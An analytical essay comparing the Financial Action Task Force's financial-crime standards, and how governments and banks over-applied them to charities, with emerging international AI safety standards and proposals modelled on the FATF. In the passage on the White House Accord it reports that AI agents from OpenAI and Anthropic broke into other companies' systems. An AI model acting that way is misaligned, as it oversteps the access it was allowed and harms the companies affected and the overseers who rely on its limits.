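# Lessons for International AI Safety Standards from the Over-Implementation of Financial Crime Standards

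## What the FATF is and how its non-binding standards take hold

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is an intergovernmental body that sets international standards against money laundering, terrorist financing and the financing of weapons of mass destruction. Money laundering means disguising the proceeds of crime as honest income. Terrorist financing means raising, moving or holding money, from a legal or illegal source, for terrorists or their attacks. The FATF's standards are not binding under international law, but almost every government has committed to them. Some governments and many banks then went well beyond what the standards required, which harmed charities, journalists and government critics. Governments are now starting to write international standards for testing advanced artificial intelligence and keeping it safe. They can learn as much from the FATF's mistakes as from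 its successes over 37 years of similar work.

### A one-year task force that stayed

The leaders of the G7, a group of seven large industrial economies, and the President of the European Commission created the FATF at a summit in Paris in July 1989. They were alarmed by drug trafficking, and the task force was one of several steps they took against it, according to the FATF's own account of the summit. They invited eight more countries to join, which brought the membership to fifteen countries and the Commission. Marshall Billingslea, then FATF president, recalled these 16 original members in a speech published for the organization's thirtieth year (FATF, 2019).

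The task force initially had a one-year mandate. In 1990 it published forty rather vague recommendations, and the political economist Susan Strange later suspected that the G7 had mainly wanted to be seen doing something. But members kept extending the mandate, and in the FATF's *Financial Action Task Force Mandate* (2019) their ministers made it open-ended from 2020.

The FATF has 40 members, according to the Austrian Ministry of Finance's *Financial Action Task Force*. These are the 38 jurisdictions listed in the FATF's *Find out about the world, a region, or a country*, including Russia, and two organisations, the European Commission and the Gulf Co-operation Council. "Jurisdictions" also covers places such as Hong Kong. Counts of 39 exclude Russia. The FATF suspended Russia on 24 February 2023 and barred it from meetings and documents, but Russia remains a member and must still implement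 the standards, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *FATF suspends Russia's membership over war in Ukraine*. Documents from early 2019 give 36 countries and two organisations because Saudi Arabia and Indonesia had not yet joined.

The FATF has a small secretariat, which had about fifteen staff in the 2010s and is based at the Paris headquarters of the OECD, a club of mostly rich economies. The secretariat has no vote. The Plenary, the meeting of all members, makes decisions by consensus and convenes at least three times a year. Under the 2019 mandate, even its "open" sessions admit only members, regional bodies and approved observers, and observers need an invitation to the closed ones. The observers at that date included development banks, police agencies, financial supervisors and United Nations offices, but no charities or human rights groups. The FATF does consult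 private firms and civil society, through an annual forum among other channels, but consulted groups do not attend the meetings where members settle the text. In June 2026 the Plenary admitted the Alliance for Financial Inclusion, a network of central banks and regulators from 83 developing economies, which gives people without bank accounts some representation, if only through their regulators.

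Most of the FATF's reach comes from nine regional bodies, such as the Eastern and Southern Africa Anti-Money Laundering Group. Each one endorses the Recommendations and reviews its own members by the FATF's method. Together they extend the standards to more than 200 jurisdictions, of which 38 are individual members of the Plenary. The regional bodies may attend the Plenary and join working groups, but they cannot vote. To reduce this imbalance, members agreed in February 2026 on measures to give the regional bodies more say. In June, a new consultative group of regional chairs met for the first time, and Jamaica and Nigeria attended the Plenary as guests in their own right (FATF, 2026).

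### The forty Recommendations

Governments assess one another against the FATF Standards, which the FATF (2012) defines as the forty Recommendations, their Interpretive Notes, and the definitions in a glossary. The present version dates from February 2012, and members last amended it in June 2026. Guidance and best-practice papers explain how a country might comply, but they are not part of the Standards, and a country can depart from them without losing marks, at least in principle. Since 2013 reviewers have also judged how well a country's system works in practice.

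The Recommendations vary a good deal in detail. Recommendation 9 is a single sentence stating that bank secrecy laws should not get in the way of the others. Some Recommendations apply to the whole government. Under Recommendation 1, a country should assess its own risks and act in proportion to them. Others apply to private businesses, and the Institute for Financial Integrity's *Understanding the FATF* (2026), a guide for compliance staff, picks out the ones that matter most to firms. A bank should check who its customers are (Recommendation 10), keep records for at least five years (11), take extra care with clients from higher-risk countries (19) and report suspicious transactions to the authorities (20). Similar duties apply to casinos, estate agents, dealers in precious metals, lawyers, accountants and cryptocurrency businesses. The Recommendations use the word "should" throughout,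 and each government has to write its own law to give them force.

For their first decade the standards dealt with money laundering. In October 2001, seven weeks after the attacks of 11 September, the FATF adopted eight Special Recommendations on terrorist financing. The eighth concerned non-profit organisations (NPOs), which the FATF defines as bodies that raise or pay out funds for charitable, social or similar purposes. Members feared that terrorists could use NPOs as a cover or a source of money. A ninth special recommendation, on cash couriers, followed in 2004. When members rewrote the standards in 2012, they merged the special recommendations into the forty, and the one on NPOs became Recommendation 8. They revised its text or notes in 2016 and 2023.

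The addition of terrorist financing changed the task. An investigator of laundering starts with a crime and follows the money it produced. Money for terrorism may come from a legal source, such as a donation or a salary, and the offence depends on where it is going. Investigators therefore have to judge whether people, causes and destinations are suspicious, and a charity working in a war zone can look suspicious on all three.

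The risk-based approach is meant to keep such suspicion in bounds by matching the strength of a measure to the assessed risk, case by case. Countries should require stricter checks where risk is high and may allow simpler ones where it is low. The FATF developed the approach in 2007 with the industry that would have to apply it. The drafting group included 14 member states, six international organisations, eight securities firms or associations and 21 representatives of banking. In its guidance, the group conceded that reasonable controls will miss some laundering and urged supervisors to give due weight to a bank's well-reasoned judgement.

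Exemptions then depend on who decides what counts as low risk, and on what evidence. The 2012 text let countries exempt financial activity carried out on "an occasional or very limited basis", without giving a figure. Britain had already set its own limits, including annual turnover from the activity of no more than £64,000 and no customer transaction above €1,000. But in 2011 the FATF complained that countries generally based exemptions on a perception of low risk, with little or no evidence.

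That complaint was about governments that did too little. The opposite mistake, imposing heavy rules on a harmless activity, took longer to be corrected, and officials who made it had less to fear from reviewers. In February 2025 FATF members rewrote Recommendation 1 to stress proportionality. Countries must now allow and encourage simplified measures where risk is lower, whereas the older guidance said only that such measures "may be permitted".

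### Why states follow rules that nobody can enforce

The ministers who approved the FATF's 2019 mandate specified that it creates no legal rights or obligations. Lawyers call such arrangements soft law, meaning nonbinding rules that states are still pressed to follow. Bello (2026), in *Soft Law, Hard Consequences*, contrasts them with United Nations Security Council Resolution 1373, which obliges every UN member to act against terrorist financing. She notes that more than 200 jurisdictions have amended their laws in response to the FATF's standards, although it has no treaty or court.

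Part of the pressure comes from peers. Members agree to undergo mutual evaluations, in which experts from other countries review their laws and results, and the FATF publishes the reports. Officials have to defend their system before colleagues from other finance ministries whom they will meet again in four months. Mexican and American delegates, for example, have described persuading the Plenary that a domestic law came closer to the standard than the reviewers had first thought.

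A country that does badly may be put on one of two public lists, the grey list of countries under increased monitoring or the harsher blacklist. The FATF cannot fine a listed country or cut it off from anything, but supervisors tell banks to take its decisions into account, and banks build them into their risk scores. On 30 October 2026 the FATF took Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco off the grey list. Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026) reports that the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, a bureau of the US Treasury, informed American financial institutions of the change and said they should consider the FATF's stance on these countries when they review their risk policies.

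Pressure on firms can start before a country is listed. A government that expects a mutual evaluation wants to show results, and in a guide for companies, the Institute for Financial Integrity warns them to expect more scrutiny and enforcement action in that period. The Institute also advises them against treating every listed country as equally risky and suggests reading the full evaluation report. A bank with few customers in a listed country has little reason to make that effort.

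Larger organisations have backed the FATF's standards. In 2005 the Security Council strongly urged all UN members to implement its Recommendations, and in 2009 the G20, the group of the largest economies, called on the FATF to name deficient countries publicly. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank use the FATF's method when they examine a country's financial sector, and the IMF led the evaluation of Austria that the Plenary adopted in February 2026 (FATF, 2026). A poor country that needs an IMF programme and a bank willing to clear its dollar payments has little choice about complying, even though the standards are formally voluntary.

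Political scientists disagree about which of these pressures leads countries to adopt the standards. Some stress power and markets. Daniel Drezner holds that the United States and the European Union cajoled and coerced others into a global standard by threatening to shut them out of US and EU markets. Beth Simmons argues that the dominant United States was unwilling to take on the burden of enforcing a binding rule, which left the FATF with embarrassment as its main tool. Jason Sharman argues that the lists branded some jurisdictions as renegades, which convinced bankers and officials there that serious losses would follow and turned them into advocates of reform.

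The evidence that listing causes economic losses is mixed. Bello writes that it reduces investor confidence, raises transaction costs and weakens ties with foreign banks, and that businesses and ordinary citizens bear these consequences while well-connected elites do not. Robert Kudrle, however, examined international banking data on blacklisted tax havens and found that listing had no consistent effect on the money they held. His data concern an earlier generation of lists, so they cannot settle what effect the grey list has today, but they suggest that a finance ministry may act to avoid a larger penalty than listing would actually bring.

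In the rival account, learning matters most. Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin describe "experimentalist governance", in which members set broad goals, let each government choose its means, compare results through peer review and then revise the goals. Much of the FATF's history fits this description. In its early years, members answered a yes-or-no questionnaire. When that yielded too little information, they asked for explanations, then sent teams of experts, then had the teams check whether laws were working as well as whether they existed. Members agreed on the core Recommendations during the first decade, when the FATF had no formal enforcement policy and some delegates explicitly rejected blacklists. In 2000 the FATF turned to a more coercive list of non-members. The IMF and the World Bank refused to cooperate while it lasted, and by 2006 the list was empty.

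Parts of this account are now out of date. Its defenders were reassured that no country had ever moved from the grey list to the blacklist, but Myanmar did in 2022. The account also covers little about whose experience influences the standards. Banks helped write the guidance on risk, while regular consultation with charities began years after the rule that governs them was introduced.

Both accounts are probably partly right. Fear seems to explain well why a small state passes its first law against money laundering, and learning why the standards have changed so much since 1990. Their relative importance matters to anyone who hopes to fix a standard by rewriting it, because if governments mostly respond to an imagined penalty, a more careful text will change their behaviour only slowly.

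A more basic objection is that the standards rested on expert opinion, with hardly any study of their effects beforehand. A one-year task force produced the first forty recommendations, and the Special Recommendations of 2001 took weeks. The FATF has long gathered specialists to share cases of how criminals move money, but knowing launderers' methods doesn't establish whether a given rule stops them. According to the Global Coalition to Fight Financial Crime's *Financial Crime Fighting in the Digital Age* (2026), which reports on a summit of officials, banks and civil society groups, compliance spending runs to hundreds of billions of dollars a year, while recorded confiscation remains small and still nobody measures the preventive effect. Bello adds that for more than a decade after 2013 no jurisdiction earned the top mark for keeping criminals from misusing companies and trusts, which includes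 making it possible to find out who really owns them.

The FATF's approach was defensible. Successful laundering goes undetected, and nobody can observe what would have happened without the rules, so a body that waited for proof would have published nothing in 1990. Given how little was known, it made sense to use broad wording that members could revise. But revision only corrects errors that somebody reports, and for most of the FATF's history its reviewers looked for measures that a country lacked rather than measures that went too far.

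### From the text to the people it reaches

FATF members agree the text of a standard, and governments then turn each "should" into a legal duty, with licences, inspections and fines. Banks and other firms turn the duty into forms, software and lists of unwelcome clients. Some drop whole groups of clients to be safe, a practice known as de-risking. As a result, a charity can find that its transfer to Syria has stalled or that its account is closing.

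Each of these actors has reasons to go further than the standard requires. The ministry wants a good evaluation and the bank wants to avoid a fine, and neither bears the loss when a charity's work is disrupted. Over-implementation means applying a standard more widely or harshly than its text requires, whatever the motive. A nervous official who puts every village association under rules meant for a few high-risk charities is over-implementing, and so is a bank that refuses all such associations as customers. Misuse is the deliberate kind, in which a government over-applies the standard for another end, such as silencing its critics. The two can be hard to tell apart from the outside, because an official who wants to shut down a human rights group and one who fears a bad evaluation may sign the same decree and cite the same Recommendation.

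## Who sets AI safety standards now, and how far the FATF comparison holds

AI has no single standard-setter like the FATF. At least seven groups of governments, companies and engineers write standards or commitments for AI, and their memberships overlap. Most address companies directly, whereas the FATF addresses governments and leaves them to regulate their own banks.

| Standard or commitment | Who writes it | Whom it covers | What follows if a firm ignores it |
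|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance from the network of AI safety institutes | Government testing bodies from nine countries and the EU | Outside testers who choose to use it | Nothing |
| ISO/IEC standards | Experts from national standards bodies | Firms that want a certificate, or whose customers ask for one | It may lose the certificate or the customer |
| European standards for the EU's AI Act | The European committees CEN and CENELEC, at the European Commission's request | Firms that sell high-risk AI systems in the EU | It has to prove in another way that it complies with the Act |
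| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | Independent experts whom the Commission appointed | Model developers that sign it | It has to prove compliance in another way, and the Commission can fine breaches of the Act |
| G7 Hiroshima reporting framework | G7 governments and the OECD | Companies that volunteer to report | Nothing |
| White House Accord | The White House and the companies | The companies that signed | No legal penalty so far |
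| Paris Declaration | Nine governments and nine companies | The signatories | No legal penalty |

### What the bodies have produced

The network of government institutes does the most technical work. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. They founded it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 they dropped "safety" from the name, which became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), and the United Kingdom became coordinator, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institutes rebrand to focus on scientific measurements* (2025).

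The network's members have run three joint tests. The third, in July 2025, concerned agents, which are AI systems that plan a course of action and use tools to carry it out. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) lists the test's subjects as leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) names participants from every member except the United States. The United States is still in the network, however, and its institute hosted a meeting in San Diego in December 2025. NIST (2026), the US standards agency that includes the institute, announced that it would keep using the talks to "advocate for U.S. interests".

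Members issued their first guidance at a meeting in Seoul in July 2026. It builds mainly on a NIST draft and advises outside testers on how to choose, run and debug automated tests. Their next work will be on agents, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its electrical counterpart, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), set standards by a vote of national standards bodies. The best-known ISO and IEC standard on AI, ISO/IEC 42001, describes how a company should organise its management of AI, and private auditors certify firms against it. The European committees write more detailed standards for the AI Act, but they missed their original 2025 deadline. If a firm follows these standards, its product is legally presumed to comply with the Act.

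The EU code of practice comes closest of these texts to having the force of law. Signing it is voluntary, but the AI Act makes the underlying duties mandatory. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the Commission can fine developers of general-purpose models from August 2026, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The code's safety chapter requires developers to show that their tests are sound, that the results hold in real use and that others can reproduce them.

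The G7 launched its Hiroshima AI Process in 2023 and published a code of conduct for AI developers that October. Since February 2025 the OECD has collected and published companies' answers to a questionnaire about the code, but it does not audit them. FATF members also used a questionnaire early on and found it too thin to rely on.

The White House Accord of 29 September 2026 followed reports by OpenAI and Anthropic that their agents had broken into other companies' systems. The signatories agreed to work with "independent auditors" on whether their systems behave as the designers intended, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). On 3 December, officials and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) set deadlines. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external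 auditor and announce a process for its internal controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have "minimum internal standards" in place and will aim to have an independent committee of its board review compliance. The terms reported in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* leave it unclear whether the six will share one minimum or each write its own.

It is also unclear how long the Accord will stay voluntary. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised working with AI companies rather than regulating them. But the White House is considering whether to give the Accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, and President Trump has talked of a ten-person board to police AI safety.

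The newest text is the Paris Declaration of 9 November 2026. Its signatories promised a common framework for evaluating the most advanced models, a public repository of non-sensitive results and channels for reporting incidents. Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom signed, as did companies including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Neither the United States nor China is on the list of signatories in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026).

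### Four proposals that borrow from the FATF

Several writers have looked at this patchwork, or at the still thinner one of 2023, and suggested the FATF as a model.

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes four possible international institutions. One of them, an Advanced AI Governance Organization, would set standards, help countries apply them and perhaps monitor compliance. Its precedents are the FATF, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) and the International Atomic Energy Agency. The paper ranks kinds of monitoring by how intrusive they are, from self-reporting, as under the Paris climate agreement, up to inspection of data centres. The FATF falls between them because it checks whether governments have adopted the rules and sometimes whether they enforce them. To encourage countries to take part, the paper suggests giving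 participants access to AI technology or computing power.

Ho and colleagues list three obstacles for this organization: slow standard-setting, reluctant states and the difficulty of keeping to an appropriate scope. The third comes close to over-implementation, because they worry that it will be hard to separate the systems that need control from the tools that everyone should be free to use. But they are concerned with where the organization sets its limits, while the FATF's trouble came largely from governments and banks that ignored limits already set.

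*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) contains the most detailed plan, called jurisdictional certification. An international body would certify a country's oversight of AI and leave individual firms to the national regulator.

1. Countries with advanced AI industries set up regulators, for example with licences for large models, large developers and large data centres, and help other countries to do the same.
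2. A group of countries founds an International AI Organization, which writes minimum standards together with national regulators.
3. The organization reviews each country and certifies those that have put the standards into law and can enforce them. The review would probably include a test of results, like the FATF's eleven "immediate outcomes".
4. Certified countries ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. They can also refuse to sell those countries chips, models and other inputs.
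5. In the stronger version, after some lead time, the organization makes these trade bans a condition of certification. A country that went on trading freely with outsiders would then lose its own certificate.

The last step is meant to overcome countries' reluctance to punish rule-breakers. Punishment also burdens the country that imposes it, so each country prefers to leave it to others. If every certified country already has the ban in its law, punishment happens by default, and stopping it takes political effort. Poorer countries could ask the organization to monitor their firms, which would save them the cost of building an agency.

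Trager and colleagues propose import rules that are much harsher than the grey list, which carries no ban on trade. The rules are also very broad, since any AI that a company used in developing a product would have to come from a certified country. Taken literally, that would cover a chair whose maker sketched it with the help of a chatbot from an uncertified country. Customs officers could not check this, and a cautious importer would probably stop buying anything from uncertified countries.

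Trager and colleagues do take some precautions. They want civil society and countries without advanced AI on the governing board, partly to keep anyone from using the organization for political ends. They also describe an IEC rule that forbids national authorities from repeating a test, so that they cannot make the process more onerous or political. That rule limits how far implementation can go, a limit the FATF lacked for most of its history, but their own design does not include it. As evidence that the model works, they cite the FATF's figure that 76% of countries complied with its Recommendations in 2022, up from 36% in 2012, and add in a footnote that the effect on laundering is hard to assess. The figure concerns laws that countries have passed and does not show whether any of them went too far.

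Shankar, in *The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is a Model for the G7*, is more interested in how the FATF grew. It began as a G7 project and now has China as a member, and he hopes the Hiroshima process can grow the same way. He would copy the national financial intelligence units, which receive banks' reports of suspicious transactions, and sees the AI safety institutes as their counterparts. He would also copy the regional bodies, since risks in Southeast Asia may differ from those in the Middle East. He doubts that the FATF's country lists would work for AI. He thinks limiting a risky country's access to advanced AI or cloud computing may be possible, but only after the G7 has agreed on much more than it has now. He is the only one of the four to mention the complaint that the FATF generates too many requirements, but he gives it half a sentence and does not say who bore the burden.

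In *I helped design the system that brought down ISIS financing*, Wagman (2026) draws on her experience chairing the FATF's risk group and running Israel's anti-money-laundering authority. She proposes that countries agree on broad norms and turn them into outcome-based criteria, because technical prescriptions would be obsolete within months. Panels of public and private experts would assess companies as well as states, which goes beyond the FATF's country reviews. Compliance would be rewarded with market access and enforced through rising costs for non-compliance. She thinks an understanding between the United States and China is essential, with a coalition such as the G20 built around it. Her only caveat about the FATF is that it is "far from perfect". It's a pity that she doesn't describe the imperfections, because she took part in the campaign against terrorist financing, the part of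 the system that hurt charities most.

### Where the comparison holds and where it breaks

The fields differ most obviously in size. FATF standards apply to banks, casinos, lawyers and estate agents in more than 200 jurisdictions. Six AI companies met White House officials in December and nine signed in Paris, which makes thirteen in total because Anthropic and OpenAI did both. A regulator overseeing thirteen firms can send people to each of them, so it has less need for crude signals such as a client's nationality or line of business. Banks use those signals because they have millions of customers and little time for each.

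That advantage would shrink if the standards spread beyond the developers of the largest models. Trager and colleagues note that far more organisations can run an advanced model than can create one, and Ho and colleagues note that each year's frontier systems are soon outdated and widely available. The FATF also started with a narrow scope, drug money in banks, which its members widened over three decades.

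A second difference is that AI changes faster, so revising standards as slowly as the FATF does would be a bigger problem. FATF members took fifteen years to revise the 2001 rule on charities, and an AI standard could be out of date by the time it is published. The network of institutes took twenty months to issue its first guidance, which leaves out agents even though members had tested them together a year earlier. Wagman's proposal to base criteria on outcomes would age better, but the FATF's history shows a drawback. The Recommendations were broad too, and nervous officials and compliance departments decided what they meant.

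AI standards have an advantage over financial crime standards in measurement, because a tester can put the same question to a model a thousand times, whereas nobody can rerun a bank's year to see how much laundering a rule prevented. It is much less certain what a test result means outside the test. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) covers tests that a machine can grade, mostly of what a model is able to do. It does not cover how to interpret the results, nor does it cover tests of safeguards, agents, a model's propensity to behave in certain ways, or how much a model helps a person do something harmful. Even for the tests it covers, the guidance warns that a model may score too high because it saw the questions in training, or too low because the tester prompted it badly. It also warns, as a critic of the FATF might, that the decision to automate grading can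 push testers towards whatever a machine can easily score, at the expense of what they wanted to know.

The White House Accord's auditors are to judge whether models behave as their designers intended. That is a question about propensity, and often about agents, and the international guidance has little on either. An auditor hired on December 31 would have a month before the date by which the board committees aim to meet. Under that pressure, people tend to check documents and procedures, because those already exist. FATF reviewers did much the same in the years when they checked whether a country had a law but not whether it worked.

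The rivalry between the United States and China is the strongest reason to doubt the comparison. Governments agree, at least officially, that they don't want drug money, but they want better AI than their rivals have, and a foreign reviewer might take their secrets home. Trager and colleagues therefore leave inspection of firms to national authorities. Kommersant's *Пятилетний цикл переговоров по безопасности ИИ не принес прогресса* (2026) reports that AI100, a long-running academic study of AI, considers rules on AI risk possible only if the two powers cooperate. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes the two as moving apart, while Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI*, reported on a new channel between them in September.

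The FATF managed without China at first, but in the 1990s a country that disliked its rules had no other financial system to use. Today, a country that loses access to American models can turn to Chinese ones, many of which anyone can download. If a standard came with penalties, the United States and China could both withstand them. The pressure would fall on countries that have no leading developer and need foreign chips, much as the grey list most affects countries that depend on foreign banks.

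The force of an international AI standard would depend on how governments could enforce it. The FATF's power rests largely on the dollar, because banks everywhere need an American partner to clear dollar payments, and the partner can end the relationship at any time. Chips give governments less leverage. Few countries make them, and the United States, Japan and the Netherlands already restrict sales to China, but a chip keeps working after the seller cuts off the buyer, and so does a downloaded model. Cloud computing is much more like a bank account, because the customer depends on the provider from day to day and the provider can quickly close the account. If governments made cloud companies responsible for what their customers do with AI, the companies would also need to know who those customers are. They would then face the choice banks faced over charities, which was whether to examine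 a small, awkward client carefully or drop it.

The small, awkward clients would include academic researchers, independent testers, small firms and the developers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone may download. The testers most closely resemble charities. A charity in a war zone sends money to places where terrorists operate, and so looks like someone financing them. Testing whether a model will help with a cyberattack requires asking it for that help, and a company can hardly tell the tester from a criminal by account activity alone. The Paris signatories want evaluation by "qualified independent evaluators", and much will depend on who decides which evaluators are qualified. If qualifying requires a large staff or a government contract, university groups will be excluded. The network's guidance already notes that outside testers are often short of money.

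These groups start from a better position than charities did in 2001, when the FATF wrote its rule on them in a few weeks. Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models, and Mistral AI, which publishes them, both signed in Paris. In the text, developers acknowledge the risk from stripped safeguards and the importance of addressing it while preserving the benefits of open-weight work, but they don't commit to any particular step. Civil society organisations joined the network's meeting in Seoul. Governments outside the main clubs are also seeking a place. The Straits Times reports that Singapore has proposed a UN framework convention on AI safety and that developing countries have asked for a bigger say. None of this guarantees anyone a vote, and the Accord, which has the nearest deadlines, is between one government and the largest companies.

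### Too little implementation or too much

Many people who work on AI safety would find this concern premature, and they have a strong case. Almost nothing in the table above is binding. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that even UK AISI, which has found dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release, has no legal power to make companies provide their models. It relies on voluntary access, which has come under threat. Hiscott and Hendrycks report that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed earlier in 2026 to stress-test each other's public models. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that September, 73% of American respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. A university lab's trouble with its cloud account looks minor compared with AI agents breaking into other companies' systems. Safeguards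 against over-implementation also give reluctant companies another argument for delay.

The critics are right that nobody is over-implementing the Hiroshima questionnaire now. But the FATF's standards were under-implemented in some areas and over-implemented in others at the same time. For over a decade, no country earned the top mark for keeping criminals from misusing companies and trusts, while governments burdened charities that had never financed terrorists. Village associations lacked the lawyers and money that shell companies had, so governments could more easily show results by regulating the associations. AI standards could go the same way, with light duties for the thirteen large companies and heavy ones for everyone who uses their models.

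During the FATF's first decade, its standards had no formal enforcement, and loose wording did little damage. After the FATF's blacklist of 2000 and the attacks of 2001, governments began within months to treat hurriedly written sentences as obligations. AI standards may now be in a similar early period, though theirs could last only a year. A serious incident could lead the White House to put the Accord into law as it stands, with whatever definition of an auditor or a safe model the companies had settled on by January.

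Trager and colleagues' plan would make such a mistake especially hard to correct. They present it as a strength that countries would need collective action to stop enforcing the rules, but that would also apply to bad rules. Until a country persuaded the others to drop a bad rule, it would have to keep enforcing it or lose its certificate.

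## Deciding whom a standard covers

Much of the trouble with Recommendation 8 came from a few words about whom it covered. The 2001 version, which FATF members carried over almost unchanged into the 2012 standards, began with an instruction to review the laws on any entity that terrorists could use to raise money. Members then singled out non-profit organisations as "particularly vulnerable" and wrote that countries should ensure that "they cannot be misused" by terrorists who pose as a charity, use a real one as a conduit or secretly divert its funds.

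### A rule for a whole sector

The worry about charities had some basis. Fatima Alsancak and Stephen Reimer note in *FATF's Recommendation 8* (2023), a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, that the 9/11 Commission found al-Qaeda had raised substantial sums by infiltrating charities, mostly in the Gulf. Al-Qaeda also ran charities of its own. But FATF members generalised from those charities to all charities. According to *Rethinking Risk*, a Just Security essay on non-profits and terrorist financing, they did so on patchy evidence, and non-profits were the only type of legal entity to get their own recommendation.

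The word "cannot" made matters worse. A government can make abuse less likely, but it can only prevent all abuse of charities by having no charities, so an official who took the wording literally had no point at which to stop. The definition of an NPO was also wide. Its list of purposes included religious and "fraternal" ones, so it covered a mosque's building fund and a village burial society as well as an aid agency in Somalia.

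Governments turned to the interpretive note for the practical measures. *Recommendation 8*, from the Caribbean regional body CFATF, reproduces the 2012 version, under which "NPOs should be licensed or registered". NPOs should also publish detailed annual accounts, keep transaction records for at least five years, and make "best efforts" to confirm the identity and good standing of their beneficiaries. For a food charity, that could mean checking the identity documents of everyone it feeds.

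Members did set limits. They asked countries to show that these measures applied to the NPOs that held a significant portion of the sector's money and did a substantial share of its work abroad, which would have spared the burial society. They also called for a targeted approach and wrote that measures "should not disrupt or discourage legitimate charitable activities". But these were general principles, and a ministry could show a foreign reviewer a register much more easily than it could show restraint. Many ministries needed evidence of compliance because reviewers in the third round of evaluations had found 57% of countries non-compliant or only partly compliant with the rule, according to the FATF's *Risk of Terrorist Abuse in Non-Profit Organisations* (2014).

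### What 102 cases can show

That report, published nearly thirteen years after the rule, was the FATF's first dedicated study of how terrorists abuse NPOs. The project team asked FATF members and regional bodies for cases, and fourteen states replied. The team analysed 102 cases, including a few it compiled from public records. It also sent NPOs a questionnaire and held workshops with them in New York and Brussels.

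In 54% of the cases, someone, usually a person inside the organisation, diverted money to terrorists or was suspected of doing so. In 45%, the NPO or its officials had known or suspected ties to a terrorist group. Recruitment occurred in 26%, and sham charities or false collectors appeared in 14%. These categories overlap. Most of the NPOs were genuine. Where the team could identify an NPO's main work, it was always a service such as housing, schooling or health care, never sport, culture or advocacy. The team concluded that closeness to an active terrorist group mattered more than geography. Of the 21 domestic cases, 14 arose in countries without a substantial terrorist presence of their own.

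The lessons for regulation vary widely from case to case. In Birmingham, three men who were planning a bomb attack collected for the charity Muslim Aid for a day and handed over $2,500. They then kept the buckets and high-visibility vests, went on collecting for several days and paid the money into their own accounts. With a similar fraud on a second charity, they diverted $23,000. No register or annual statement would have stopped them, because Muslim Aid didn't know they were still collecting.

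Reporting did help in another case. A religious charity for a diaspora community declared payments to recipients it had no legal right to fund. The regulator then audited the charity and traced $130,000 to what the regulator believed was a front for a terrorist group. The charity blamed the rush to help after a natural disaster, paid penalties and kept its registration. In a third case, police arrested a charity's founder and seized $60,000, but no court had convicted the founder when the team counted the case in its total.

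The team deliberately counted cases of "substantial risk" as well as proven abuse, because investigators of terrorist financing try to act before an attack. Where the team knew how the authorities had intervened, 88% of the interventions involved administrative measures or sanctions lists and only 25% involved criminal charges. Including these cases is a reasonable way to learn how abuse happens, but courts had tested only a minority of the cases. States also chose which cases to send and removed the names from most, so outsiders can't check those.

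A collection of bad cases cannot show what share of NPOs are abused either. Nobody knows how many NPOs exist, and in the late 1990s the nonprofit sectors of just 35 countries employed the equivalent of more than 39 million full-time workers. The team acknowledged that reliable statistics were very difficult to obtain, but still wrote that abuse was "commonly the result" of weak governance or oversight. To establish that, it would have needed to compare the abused NPOs with equally lax ones that terrorists had not abused.

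A working group of NPOs made a similar complaint in a letter to the FATF that August, according to the Charity & Security Network, an American group that works on how security rules affect charities. The working group warned against extrapolating from the cases to the sector worldwide and objected that the team had conflated vulnerability with risk. A charity with an unlocked cash box is vulnerable, but it is at risk only if a terrorist is nearby and wants the cash.

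The sample included no advocacy groups, which left governments with no evidence for regulating human rights groups under this rule, and those were the groups that some governments most wanted to regulate. Because of how the team gathered its cases, though, the sample doesn't prove that terrorists never use advocacy groups.

Later national assessments have suggested that the problem is small relative to the size of the sector. Britain's 2020 national risk assessment rated the overall risk of terrorist financing through NPOs as low, but considerably higher in certain parts of the sector. The US Treasury concluded in 2022 that the vast majority of American charities face little or no risk. Both countries have tax offices or regulators that already monitor charities, so their results may not apply to a country that borders a war and has no such office. But they show that a government can look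 for the risky part of the sector and leave the rest alone.

### Two rewrites

The 2014 team avoided recommending any policy, but in June 2016 FATF members rewrote Recommendation 8 and its note to align them with the team's study, according to the FATF's list of amendments. A coalition of NPOs had campaigned for the change for almost three years.

Members deleted "particularly vulnerable". They now asked countries to review only the laws on NPOs that each country had identified as vulnerable to terrorist financing, and to apply "focused and proportionate measures" to those NPOs. They added that the rule did not cover all NPOs and that a "one-size-fits-all" approach was inconsistent with it. They also turned the commands in the note into suggestions. For example, NPOs "could be required to license or register", which was one of several measures countries could use "in whole or in part, depending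 on the risks identified". In a footnote, members explained that countries did not need a special register, since other bodies, such as tax offices, often had the charities on file already.

Statewatch (2016), a civil liberties group, reported that the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, a coalition member, had said the new text removed the argument for misusing the standard to close civic space. However, when the FATF (2023) announced the next rewrite, it acknowledged that "serious issues remained" despite the many improvements that earlier clarifications had brought.

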